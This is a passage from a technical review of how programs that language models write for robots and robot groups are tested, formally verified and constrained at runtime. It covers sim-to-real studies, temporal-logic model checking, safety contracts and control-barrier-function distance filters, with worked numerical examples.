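In *ReSkill*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eight real tasks in a simulator, developed a program for each, and ran each finished program ten times in simulation and ten times in the real world. The success rate fell from 90% in simulation to 77.5% in the real world. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 24 percentage points.

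Every task had one or two fewer successes on hardware than in simulation. The two hardest tasks in both were sweeping and passing a block between the arms. The loss looks roughly uniform across tasks, but each task had only one program, so the results can't show whether competing programs would have kept their ranking.

Sun and colleagues traced each of the 18 hardware failures to the first step that went wrong. Eight occurred during physical interaction, such as a block slipping as one arm passed it to the other. Six were perception failures caused by reflections or hidden objects. In the remaining four, sensor errors made the program move on to the next step too early or too late. Robots in a group could easily fail in this last way, for example by leaving a meeting point because each has wrongly detected that all the others have arrived.

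*Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the ten tasks that succeeded in simulation also succeeded on the robot. With so few tasks, a 95% interval for the transfer rate runs from 44% to 97%. None of the eight tasks that failed in simulation succeeded on the robot, so the simulation results helped predict which tasks would work.

During the real runs, however, GPT-6 Astra could look at the scene again, retry and change its approach, so they did not test a finished code policy, which would have to handle the same surprises without the model's help. The retries may have hidden part of the gap between simulation and reality. A safety layer also blocked actions that exceeded its limits, which may have widened the gap.

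Hardware runs can also improve the simulator. *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), a system for two-armed robots with dexterous hands, runs finished programs on the robot after each round of development. It then corrects the simulator's physical parameters or task rules wherever the results differ from those in simulation, and the next round refines the same program in the corrected simulator.

In *ASPIRE* (2026), the agent uses lessons from simulation to write new code for a different real robot, instead of transferring a finished program. These lessons raised the success rate for lifting a soda can from 65% to 95%. For a bowl-placing task that already worked, the lessons only reduced the effort needed.

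Nobody appears to have published paired results of this kind for a group of robots running code written by a language model. A study would need to run several programs for each task, unchanged, in simulation and on the same number of real robots, with the robots relying on their own sensors. It should also record the first step that went wrong in each failed run. If most failures began with contact between robots or lost messages, correcting the simulator with measurements from a single robot would not fix them.

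## Checking a program against formal requirements

Successful test runs can't rule out a failure that none of them triggered. Formal methods can go further. A person or a language model writes the requirement in mathematical notation, and a computer then checks recorded runs against it, looks for a run that breaks it, or checks every run that a mathematical model of the robots allows.

### Writing the requirement as a formula

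Suppose two robots, A and B, must always stay at least 0.5 metres apart, and each must eventually reach its goal. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, expresses this as

G (*d* ≥ 0.5) ∧ F *a* ∧ F *b*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *d* | Distance in metres between the centres of the two robots |
| *a*, *b* | "A is at its goal" and "B is at its goal", each true or false at any moment |
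| G | Always: what follows holds at every moment |
| F | Eventually: what follows holds now or at some later moment |
| ∧ | And |

"Both robots should reach their goals" has several plausible translations, and small changes in the formula alter its meaning. F *a* ∧ F *b* lets A arrive and leave before B arrives. F (*a* ∧ *b*) requires both robots to be at their goals at the same time, and F G *a* requires A to arrive and stay.

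The formula needs both "always" and "eventually", because two robots that never move still satisfy the distance requirement. Li and colleagues mention a real case from factory control, where sabotaged programs that never finish would have satisfied the obvious safety formula for a valve. "Eventually" rules out such programs, but no recording can prove that a robot broke it, because a robot that hasn't arrived after ten minutes might still arrive later. Testers therefore add a deadline, such as F[0,60] *a* for "A arrives within 60 seconds".

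Formulas can also expose an impossible request before any robot moves. If the two goals are 0.4 metres apart, the robots can't both stand on them and keep the required distance apart. Li and colleagues describe Lang2LTL, a system that translated 52 commands for a robot dog into temporal logic. Twelve of the commands were impossible to carry out, and the planner rejected all 12. Code as Policies, given the same commands, carried out 23 acceptably and did not identify the impossible ones.

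### Checking recorded runs

The simplest formal check is to run the program, record what happens and evaluate the formula on the recording. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (2023) introduced RoboEval, which does this for programs that language models write for a single service robot. RoboEval runs each program in a simplified simulator from several starting states, then uses temporal logic to check the sequence of actions.

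*Robo-Instruct* (2024) describes one of RoboEval's 16 tasks, in which a robot must fetch a marker from the classroom that has no whiteboard. The robot has to search the classrooms in turn until it finds the right one. A test that checked only whether the robot ended up with a marker would pass a program that took one from the wrong room.

The system must also record the two robots' positions often enough. If the robots can approach each other at up to 1 metre per second and the system records their positions every 0.1 seconds, the true distance can fall at most 5 centimetres below the smallest recorded value. If it records them every 0.5 seconds, the true distance can fall up to 25 centimetres below that value, so a run with a smallest recorded distance of 0.62 metres could have broken the rule.

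### Searching for a run that fails

A plain pass doesn't show how close the robots came to failing. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities such as distance, provides a robustness score. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the margin. For the distance requirement, the score is

*ρ* = min over all times *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 0.5).

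If the robots' closest approach is 0.62 metres, the run scores 0.12 metres. For "eventually", the score uses the best moment of the run instead of the worst, and requirements joined by "and" get the lowest of their individual scores.

Suppose A drives east and B drives north, both at 0.5 metres per second, on paths that cross. B reaches the crossing 1.75 seconds after A, so their closest approach is 0.5 × 1.75 / √2, or about 0.62 metres. A search can vary when and where A starts.

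| A's delay | A's start moved back by | Closest approach | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 0.62 m | 0.12 m |
| 0.2 s | 0 cm | 0.55 m | 0.05 m |
| None | 10 cm | 0.55 m | 0.05 m |
| 0.2 s | 10 cm | 0.48 m | −0.02 m |

The two changes break the rule only when combined. A pass-or-fail test would return "pass" for the first three rows, which would not help guide the search. The score falls when a change brings the run closer to breaking the rule, so the search can keep that change and try more like it. The failing run is called a counterexample, and a language model can use it to repair the program.

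A program may still be unsafe even if the search finds no counterexample. The score may stop falling before the search reaches a violation, and a program with an "if" statement can go from a comfortable margin to a collision after a tiny change in the test conditions. Larger groups also add more numbers for the search to vary, with 30 for ten robots that each have two starting coordinates and a delay.

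*T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses robustness scores to test Python controllers that a language model writes for one simulated robot. Each controller must score above zero on every case in an expert-compiled library, which includes tight deadlines and awkward obstacles. Otherwise, the model writes a new one. With DeepSeek's reasoning model or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole system succeeded in over 97% of tasks in one scenario and over 93% in another. The library is fixed, so the system doesn't search for the worst case, but adding a search would take little extra work because the simulator and the score already exist.

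### Searching every possible state

Model checking exhaustively searches a mathematical model made up of states and transitions. A state records everything relevant at one moment, such as where each robot is, which step its program has reached and whether a door is open. A transition leads from one state to a possible next one.

The model checker starts from the initial states and follows every transition until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state where the robots are too close, the path to that state is a counterexample. For an "eventually" requirement, it looks for a loop that never reaches the goal. Two robots that keep backing away from a doorway to let each other through would produce such a loop.

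The difficulty is the number of states. If each robot can be in 20 positions, three robots have 20³ = 8,000 joint positions and ten have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Searching those 10 trillion at a million per second would take almost four months. If each robot can also be working or broken, ten robots have 1,024 times as many states, and the search would take more than 300 years.

Abstraction reduces the number of states by merging them. If the 20 positions become 5 zones, ten robots have only about 10 million joint positions. This is safe as long as the simplified model still allows everything the real robots can do, but it causes false alarms. On a grid of half-metre squares, for example, robots in neighbouring squares might be touching or nearly a metre apart. The model checker must treat them as touching, so it may reject a good program.

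Another kind of abstraction treats identical robots as interchangeable and records only how many are in each position. That leaves about 20 million possibilities for ten robots. The abstraction doesn't work if each robot has its own goal, as in GenSwarm's encircling program.

Compositional proof checks parts separately and combines the results. Suppose ten robots each have their own lane with 20 positions, and the lanes are far enough apart that robots in different lanes cannot collide. The proof then only needs to show that each robot stays in its lane, which means checking 10 × 20 = 200 positions instead of 10 trillion combinations of positions. It assumes that every robot stays in its lane, even if a wheel breaks.

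Checking the robots in pairs doesn't prove that the group is safe. A third robot could make robot A swerve into robot B, and a check of A and B alone would not include that third robot. Pairwise checking is tempting because there are few cases to check. Ten robots form 45 pairs with 400 joint positions each, or 18,000 in total.

### Verifying programs that a language model wrote

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) apply model checking to programs written by GPT-4o-mini. Fixed rules turn each program into a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions. They combine the automaton with a model of the surroundings in which anything the robot senses may change at any step.

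In one example, an outdoor robot had to turn right at a junction under the rule

G (pedestrian → X ¬ drive).

The arrow means "if … then", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not". Whenever the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not send a driving command at the next step. One program stopped the robot for a pedestrian and then made it drive on without checking again. The model checker rejected this program because a second pedestrian could arrive in the meantime, but another program passed.

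Assuming that the surroundings can do anything is cautious and requires no model of physics, but it only works for rules about how a program reacts. It can't prove that two robots stay 0.5 metres apart, because under that assumption they could get too close at any step, whatever their programs do. It could prove that each robot sends a stop command when it senses the other nearby, but not that the robots stop in time, which depends on their speed and brakes.

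Yang and colleagues also prove that verified programs remain safe when a robot runs them one after another, provided the transitions between them are safe. For example, if one program ends just as the robot detects a pedestrian and the next begins by driving, the sequence breaks the rule to stop for pedestrians, although each program obeys it. The theorem doesn't cover programs that run at the same time. Two robots that each enter a junction only when it looks empty might check it at the same moment and both enter.

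In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) use the model checker's results to revise the prompt. GPT-4o writes the automaton itself, and the revisions aim to make the automaton break fewer of 15 driving rules. Average compliance on test tasks reached 86% (about two broken rules per automaton), or 95% with worked examples in the prompt.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which gives each task a contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold at all times, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot. For the two-robot task, keeping the minimum distance could be an invariant, an empty junction could be a guard, and losing track of the other robot could be an abort condition.

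SafeGate uses GPT-4o to list the hazards in a command and matches them to templates that the researchers wrote. It then applies fixed rules to approve the command, refuse it or ask the user for more information. For approved commands, SafeGate draws up the contract and uses Z3, an automatic logic solver, to check the plan before the robot moves. It also monitors the contract during the run.

SafeGate approved 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. Two earlier systems based on formal constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, approved 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. This comparison tested only command screening. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts and the plan check with one robot and reported the results qualitatively, so there is little evidence of how often those parts catch an error.

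In *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) make checking easier by restricting the programming language. In their system, VeBot, the language model writes commands such as "forward 3" instead of Python. A compiler rejects malformed commands and programs that skip a required step, such as starting the mapping software before driving to a position. VeBot then checks the program one section at a time against the current map, and the robot executes only the sections that pass.

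In 15 tasks with one real robot, VeBot succeeded 14 times with GPT-4o, compared with six for Code as Policies. But a task counted as a success if the program ran without errors, so a robot that fetched the wrong bottle could have passed. VeBot also checks each stretch of the path only before the robot starts it. At half a metre per second, "forward 3" takes six seconds, long enough for another robot to drive into its path.

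People wrote the rules in these four systems, but a language model can also write them. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) have one model write both the specification and the code for a robot arm, and a logic solver compares the two. The comparison catches code that contradicts the specification, but not a misreading that appears in both.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, try to keep the plan independent of the formula used to check it. Their system plans missions for one simulated farm robot. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent writes the plan, and another writes the formula without seeing the plan. A separate tool generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether those runs match the request. A model checker compares the plan with the formula only after this step.

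This check caught an ambiguity in a request for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean two readings between the trees, two of each tree or one of each. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the agent corrected its formula. Because the two agents use the same model, they may still misread some requests in the same way.

### Formal checks for groups

A specification for a group also has to state who waits for whom. LIrAs, a language for tasks that humans and robots share, does this by numbering the steps, and nobody starts step 2 until everyone has finished step 1. *Preliminary Study of DSL Code Generation for Robotics with LLMs* (Tagliaferro, Lestingi and Rossi, 2026) tested the small model Llama-2-7B by having it write 60 LIrAs specifications. An expert graded them, and none got the synchronisation right. Llama 2 is an old model, and current ones would almost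 certainly do better. The researchers plan to add formal verification.

In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) have small language models arrange approved actions into behaviour trees, which determine what simulated swarm robots do next. After extra training and with two examples in the prompt, one model produced a well-formed tree that used only approved actions in 49 of 50 cases. Such a tree could still make the robots do something other than what the user asked. Majeed and Majid leave formal verification for later.

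*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic on a much larger scale, in a simulation of 40 flying, legged, wheeled and tracked robots responding to an accident at a chemical plant. Temporal-logic formulas set the rules and the permitted order of tasks, such as putting out a fire before rescuing the injured. Language models wrote the sequence of subtasks, and ready-made software moved the robots.

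In an 11-minute mission, the system handled 41 tasks with 155 subtasks and followed every ordering rule. In a separate comparison, its success rate was 96%, against 76% for the best alternative. The operator made 140 inputs during the mission, or about one every five seconds, so a person contributed substantially to the result. The formulas cover only the order of the work, so they don't show that the robots keep their distance while doing it.

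*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) includes checks for collisions, but no language model was involved. The researchers wrote one version of a mobile robot system as a mathematical model in Timed Rebeca, a language for model checking, and another as a simulation in ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software. The model checker predicted rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can miss, and repeated simulations under similar conditions confirmed them.

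| Work | Who wrote the rules | What the language model wrote | What the check covers | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2024) | Researchers | Program | Automaton made from the program | One |
| Yang and colleagues (2025) | Researchers | Automaton | The same automaton | One |
| Obi and colleagues | Researchers, as templates | Hazard list and plan | Command, plan and run | One |
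| Nie and colleagues | Researchers | Program | Syntax, then each stretch before it runs | One |
| Ahn and colleagues | Language model | Program and specification | Program against specification | One arm |
| Zuzuárregui and Carpin | Language model | Plan and formula | High-level plan | One, simulated |
| Chen and colleagues | Researchers | Plan | Order of tasks | 40 simulated, plus a hardware fleet |
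| Trinh and colleagues | Researchers | Nothing | Hand-written mathematical model | Several, simulated |

None of this work formally verifies a multi-robot controller written by a language model. In the verified systems with more than one robot, a language model wrote either only the plan or nothing.

### Does "verified" mean safe?

It is tempting to conclude that a verified program is safe. That conclusion depends on three premises:

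1. The formula matches what the user intends.
2. The mathematical model matches the robots and their surroundings.
3. The checked code is the code that runs.

If all three hold, no run can violate the user's intention, but if any fails, the robots may collide even though the proof is correct.

#### The formula and the intention

The best-known measurement of translation errors comes from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a language model turns a description into a formal planning problem. Li and colleagues report that when GPT-4o was given no examples, 94.4% of the problems it wrote were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the description. In about 70% of cases, a planner could therefore have found a correct solution to a problem that differed from the one described.

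That result came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would very likely do much better. Li and Zhao ran AutoTAMP, an earlier system that translates instructions into signal temporal logic, and also found that translation caused most failures, but they too used GPT-4o.

In a newer evaluation, Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the plan matched the user's intention. The system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts when the request used exact terms, in 19 of 25 when the wording was vaguer, such as "low" instead of "less than 30°C", and in all 20 attempts at missions from farmers. These figures aren't directly comparable with Planetarium's, because the tasks differ and the system could retry up to ten times.

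A translation can be accurate and still dangerous, as one of the farmers' missions shows. The farmer asked for a 300-foot row of beans in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The system had the field's dimensions, but its plan would still have taken the robot out of the field. The results table lists what appears to be the same mission as successful in all five attempts. The plan matched the farmer's request, and no formula required the robot to stay in the field.

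The type of formula may have contributed. Zuzuárregui and Carpin allow only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, which excludes "always". For a mission that ends, "until" can often do the same job. With U for "until", the two-robot requirement becomes

(*d* ≥ 0.5) U (*a* ∧ *b*),

which means that the robots keep their distance until both are at their goals. "Stay in the field until the job is done" would work in the same way.

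People make mistakes in formulas too. In *LAD-VF*, Yang and colleagues intend one rule to make the robot stop after it sees a pedestrian:

G (pedestrian → F stop).

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot could drive past the pedestrian, stop a kilometre later and still satisfy the rule. The 2024 rule with "next" is much stricter.

The 2024 paper has a formula problem of its own. One of its printed driving rules is

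G (¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬ stop sign) → X ¬ stop),

where ∨ means "or". The part in brackets is false only when there is a stop sign and no pedestrian or car. The rule therefore forbids the robot to stop at a stop sign when nobody is around. The second "not" is probably a misprint, but a model checker would enforce the formula exactly as written. Yang and colleagues also used programs that passed all their rules to train GPT-4o-mini further. If they used the printed version, they trained it to ignore such stop signs.

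Some systems, such as SELP, guard against translation errors by sampling several formulas for the same request and looking for agreement among them. This helps with random errors, but not when the model misreads a request the same way every time.

Users can check the formula if the system presents it in readable language with a fixed meaning. "The centres of A and B are always at least 0.5 metres apart" is as precise as the formula and easy to understand. A user who meant the gap between the robots' edges would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. For short requirements, this is probably the best safeguard available.

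Asking users to confirm requirements works less well when a requirement is missing. The farmer would have confirmed "plant a 300-foot row". Showing users some runs that the formula allows, especially odd ones, would help. In the two-robot task, the system could show A reaching its goal and driving off again before B arrives, then ask whether that is acceptable. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system can already show example runs to a person, although their experiments used GPT-5 instead.

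#### The mathematical model and the robots

A proof covers only what the mathematical model includes. In the crossing example, the program is provably safe in a model where A always starts on time, but a delay of just over a third of a second is enough to break the rule. The usual remedy is to include more behaviour in the model than the robots can produce, for instance by allowing any delay up to one second. The proof then covers every such delay, but the model has more states and the check gives more false alarms.

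Sensors create a similar problem. In the junction example, "pedestrian" means that the robot's detector reports a pedestrian. The proof shows that the program responds to the report, but not that the detector detects every pedestrian. For a group of robots, the mathematical model also has to include lost messages and broken robots, because otherwise the proof doesn't cover them.

Trinh and colleagues compare their mathematical model with the ROS 2 simulation and adjust its level of detail until the two behave alike in selected scenarios. They also say that a movement action should take more than twice the interval between laser scans, which means more than 0.2 seconds with a scan every 0.1 seconds. This calibration makes the model more credible, but the ROS 2 system is itself a simulation.

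#### The checked code and the running code

The third premise often fails. In *LAD-VF*, the model checker examines an automaton that GPT-4o wrote. If the robot runs separate code, that code may behave differently from the automaton. The 2024 method is stronger because it builds the automaton from the program itself, although its conversion rules cover only certain program structures. After the farm robot's plan is checked, another program breaks it into detailed actions, so the check would not catch an error in that step.

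Code that changes during a mission, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, is even harder to verify, because a proof about the old program doesn't apply to the new one. Verifying each program separately would not be enough, because the robots might collide only while some run the old program and others run the new one. The mathematical model would have to include these mixed groups, or the robots would have to stop until all of them had the new version.

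## Limits enforced while the robots run

A proof made before a mission depends on assumptions about how the robots and their surroundings will behave, whereas a check that runs during the mission can measure what is happening. A check that keeps two robots half a metre apart needs their positions, but it works the same way whether a programming error, a lost message or a gust of wind brought them together. It can therefore stop failures that nobody thought to test for, provided they affect something it measures.

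Such checks come in three forms, which can also work together.

| Component | What it does when two robots get too close | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Alerts a person or another program | A measurement and a threshold |
| Safety filter | Changes the program's commands just enough to keep the distance | A model of how commands affect the distance |
| Fallback controller | Takes over from the program, for example to stop both robots | A manoeuvre that is safe from where the robots are |

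A monitor has to raise the alarm early. If two robots approach each other at 0.5 metres per second each and the operator takes two seconds to react, the robots get 2 metres closer in that time. A fallback controller acts at once but interrupts the task while it is in control. For example, the protection layer on the TurtleBots made them turn on the spot. A filter interferes least because it leaves safe commands unchanged.

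### A distance filter for two robots

Suppose two robots move exactly as commanded and must stay at least 0.5 metres apart. With *d* for the distance between them, define

*h* = *d*² − 0.5².

This is positive while the robots are far enough apart and zero at the limit. Control engineers call such a function a control barrier function. The filter allows only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*,

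where *α* sets how quickly the robots may use up their margin. When *h* is large, they may approach quickly. When *h* reaches zero, they may not approach at all.

If the robots drive straight at each other at speed *v* each, *d* shrinks at 2*v*, so *h* changes at a rate of −4*dv*. The condition becomes

*v* ≤ *α*(*d*² − 0.25) / (4*d*).

With *α* = 1 per second, each robot may drive at up to 3.75/8, or about 0.47 metres per second, when the robots are 2 metres apart. At 1 metre, the limit is 0.75/4, or about 0.19 metres per second.

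In *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) use the same function and give each robot half of the allowed approach. Each robot then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one its program output. The robot needs to know the other robot's position but not its plans.

*SkySim* (2026), a simulator in which a language model gives drones their destinations, uses a simpler method. Each drone moves towards its destination at a speed proportional to the distance left, and a repulsive push starts only when another drone comes within 0.8 metres. The paper calls this a hard safety constraint, but drones can still get closer than 0.8 metres, and how much closer depends on where they are going. With an illustrative repulsion gain of 10, two drones meeting head-on would stop 0.5 metres apart if each had 3 metres still to go, and 0.2 metres apart if each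 had 6.

### Safe but stuck

Suppose each robot's destination lies behind the other robot. Both programs command full speed ahead, and the filter reduces the speed to the limit. The condition then holds with equality, so *h* shrinks exponentially.

| Time | Distance | Speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 47 cm/s |
| 1 s | 1.28 m | 27 cm/s |
| 2 s | 0.87 m | 15 cm/s |
| 5 s | 0.52 m | 1.2 cm/s |
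| 10 s | 0.50 m | Less than 0.1 mm/s |

The robots keep the required distance but never arrive, which is called a deadlock. The filter restricts only the part of the velocity that points at the other robot, so either robot could step aside, but neither program commands sideways motion. Grover and colleagues prove that this head-on arrangement always ends in deadlock, even if one program drives its robot harder than the other. In their experiments, three real Khepera robots using such a filter also got stuck and needed a person to free them. A small disturbance can break a deadlock, but the robots may fall back into it.

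*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports deadlock with every barrier-function method it tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. Its solution is to detect the deadlock and make the vehicles turn away from each other for 100 time steps. These commands also pass through the safety filter, so a mistake in the escape manoeuvre shouldn't cause a collision. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) looks for the symmetry that leads to a deadlock and slightly changes a robot's speed before the robots meet.

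Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, study robots in narrow, crossing corridors where none can move aside. Their controller includes a preference for which robot in each pair should yield, but doesn't fix the order in which they cross. They derive conditions under which deadlock can't occur, and test the controller in simulation. The controller is centralised and needs every robot's position and speed, so a swarm whose robots sense only their neighbours can't use it.

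### Old position data

A filter can only be as accurate as its distance readings. Suppose two robots are driving towards each other at 0.47 metres per second each, and both position readings are 0.2 seconds old. The robots get 19 centimetres closer in that time. When the data show 2 metres, the true distance is 1.81 metres, and the speed limit should be 0.42 metres per second.

Whether this breaks the distance rule depends on *α*. With *α* = 1, the robots slow down early enough to stay 0.5 metres apart. With *α* = 5 and a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the data show them 0.74 metres apart. By then the true distance is 0.54 metres, and the robots come within about 0.41 metres of each other before the filter makes them back away.

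The simplest fix is to raise the minimum distance in the filter by 20 centimetres, the most the gap between two robots can shrink in 0.2 seconds. However, the robots would then also keep farther apart when the data are fresh, which could be a problem in a doorway.

### Three robots and conflicting limits

Real robots also need time to brake. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, therefore limit how fast two robots may approach each other to

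√(2*A*(*d* − *D*)),

where *D* is the minimum distance and *A* is the braking strength of both robots added together. This is the highest speed from which the pair can still stop in time. It works for two robots but can fail for three.

Suppose robot B stands still in a narrow lane, with A and C 1 metre away on either side. A and C both drive towards B at 1.1 metres per second. All three can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and the minimum distance is 0.5 metres.

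| Pair | Distance | Approach speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 m | 1.1 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| B and C | 1 m | 1.1 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| A and C | 2 m | 2.2 m/s | 2.45 m/s |

Every pair is within its limit, but the robots can no longer stay far enough apart. The limits for A and B and for B and C each depend on B backing away from the other robot, and B cannot back away from both. Even if A and C brake as hard as they can, they end up 79 centimetres apart, and B needs a metre between them.

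Wu and colleagues prove that such traps also exist on an open floor, where robots can swerve. Even when each robot counts on less braking, the traps reappear in large enough teams.

In a simulated warehouse with no language model, eight robots and four people who ignored them, the filter reduced the share of 40-second episodes with a distance violation from 100% to 22%. With four copies of the warehouse side by side and 32 robots, the share was 70%. Four independent warehouses would give about 63%, so most of the increase probably comes from having more chances for a violation. All 466 violations that the researchers traced began within a second of a conflict between limits. The intrusions were usually small, with a median depth of 10% to 17% of the required distance.

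A filter can also fail to generalise. The researchers compared their filter, which derives its rules from a formal description of robot and payload types, with one that used a hand-written table. The two did about equally well on the original team. When new types of robot joined, the filter with the hand-written table had violations in 89% of episodes, compared with 20% for the filter with derived rules. The table had no entry for the new drones, so the filter used a default minimum distance of 0.5 metres from people, although the rule for flying robots was 1 metre. A developer who adds a new type of robot to a fleet therefore has to check the filter as well as the program.

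### SwarmGPT

*SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2025) passes the output of a language model that choreographs drone shows through a filter. The model, GPT-4, receives the beat times, loudness and chords of a song and decides where the drones should be at each beat, but doesn't write a controller. It can give coordinates for every drone or choose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a spiral or a wave, and set their parameters.

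The choice makes a large difference as the group grows. A plan counted as usable if it had the right format and didn't send two drones to the same place at once, whether or not the show matched the request. When GPT-4 wrote coordinates, about half of the plans were usable for 10 drones, fewer than 20% for 50 drones, and eventually none as the group grew further. With ready-made movements, about 65% were still usable for 200 drones. Letting the model correct its mistakes up to twice brought the rate to between 85% and 100%. Users check whether the show matches their request by watching a simulation, and then ask for changes. Ten people who tried to make a show faster, higher or less circular managed it in about two minutes.

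The filter turns the plan into flight paths. For each drone, it repeatedly solves an optimisation problem covering a short time ahead. The path must be smooth, reach the planned positions on the beat, stay inside the arena, and respect limits on speed and thrust. It must also avoid a zone around each nearby drone that is large enough to allow for the air that drone pushes down. The filter can therefore change a drone's route between beats but not its planned position on each beat. If the plan includes something impossible, the optimisation may not find a solution.

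Across 15 shows with 20 simulated drones, the filter moved the drones an average of 8.5 centimetres from their planned paths when GPT-4 used ready-made movements and 23 centimetres when it wrote coordinates. *Swarm-GPT* (Jiao, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version that used GPT-3.5 and nine simulated drones, gives a better idea of how often correction was necessary. Filtering raised the number of collision-free plans from 21 of 97 to all 97, counting flight through another drone's downdraught as a collision. With no failures in 97 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Newer models would probably need less correction.

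Schuck and colleagues simulated shows with up to 200 drones and flew shows with up to 20. But they calculated the filtered paths for the flights before take-off, to avoid delays and make sure the optimisation found a solution. During the show, each drone followed its prepared path with an average error of about 5 centimetres. The flights demonstrate that a filter can repair a language model's plan, but they didn't test limits enforced in the air. If one drone had drifted off course, the prepared paths would not have made the others avoid it. The filter is fast enough to run during flight, so such a test should be possible.

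### A language model as supervisor

In SwarmGPT, the language model finishes its work before the show starts. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey systems in which the model stays involved while the robots run. They argue that it should act as a slow supervisor that sets goals, while a fast conventional controller keeps the robots stable. They propose to analyse the model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost message and a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size. The last comparison seems the weakest, because a controller can tolerate a goal that is 10 centimetres off but can't make up for a requirement that the model left out.

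*UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for drones. A person gives an instruction, and a language model turns it into a formation. At regular intervals, the model checks whether the drones' positions match the instruction and corrects the formation if they don't. Between checks, each drone adjusts its velocity using only its neighbours' positions relative to its own.

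The formal guarantee covers this last part. If *e*₀ is the formation error just after a check, the error *t* seconds later is at most

*e*₀ e^(−*λt*) + (*w*/*λ*)(1 − e^(−*λt*)).

Here *λ* is the rate at which the formation corrects itself, which depends on which drones are neighbours, and *w* is the largest effect disturbances can have. With illustrative values of *λ* = 0.5 per second and *w* = 0.1 metres per second, an error of 2 metres falls to at most 0.35 metres after five seconds, and the bound never drops below 0.2 metres.

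The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each drone keeps the same neighbours until the next check, and the neighbours form a connected network.
- The desired relative positions stay the same between checks, and any moving targets move in a way that lets the drones hold them.
- Wind and target speeds have known upper limits.
- Apart from wind, the drones move exactly as commanded.

In one simulation, 24 drones followed three cars that suddenly split up. The formation could not hold, so the proof's assumptions failed when the user most needed the system to cope. The drones still followed the cars, but in distorted groups that could be uneven in size, until the model rebalanced them at the next check. Zhang and colleagues regard the assumptions as convenient for the proof but not necessary for the system to work. They demonstrated the system in six simulated scenarios and did not test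 it on hardware.

The guarantee also doesn't cover collisions. Suppose two drones should hover 2 metres apart, with drone 1 to the west, but start at the same height with their positions swapped. Under the published control law, each flies straight towards its correct side, and they collide midway after about a third of a second. The formation error shrinks as guaranteed throughout, so a real system would also need a distance filter.

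The language model's check compares the whole group with what the user asked for, which a distance filter can't do. It could detect that robots told to gather have formed two clusters. But the model can judge wrongly, and the scenarios don't measure how often it misses a problem or corrects a formation that was fine.

### Robots that diagnose themselves and each other

Strobel and colleagues propose having the robots do the checking. In their crop-survey simulation, the prompt asks each robot's language model to discuss anything unusual with the others. The robots noticed their own disabled wheels and two other problems that the prompt didn't mention: an injured person in the field and a robot whose faulty sensor reported only weeds.

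A robot can detect disabled wheels by self-diagnosis, since it can see that its own position isn't changing. The faulty sensor required peer diagnosis, because the robot's readings looked odd only when compared with the others'. These were demonstrations with GPT-4o, and nobody measured how often the robots would suspect a healthy neighbour. They might do so when a robot spends a minute in a real patch of weeds, because it would look much like the faulty one.

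Peer diagnosis works best when one robot differs from the rest, and is much weaker against errors in a shared program. If every robot wrongly measures distance from the centres instead of the edges, their readings agree and no robot stands out. Peer diagnosis also depends on radio contact, because a robot out of range can't receive its neighbours' diagnosis, and they can't tell whether it has broken down or fallen behind.

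Self-diagnosis would still work for such a robot. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues in which new code left some robots behind, a robot that detected it wasn't moving could at least have signalled for help, if its detection code was still intact.

### Code that the model can't rewrite

Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest keeping such code out of the model's reach. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside researchers upload programs to run on its robots, provides a precedent. Its operators have to protect the robots without restricting too much what people can upload, so they pass the uploaded commands through a barrier filter that changes them as little as possible (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016, *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*). Programs written by a language model can be treated the same way.

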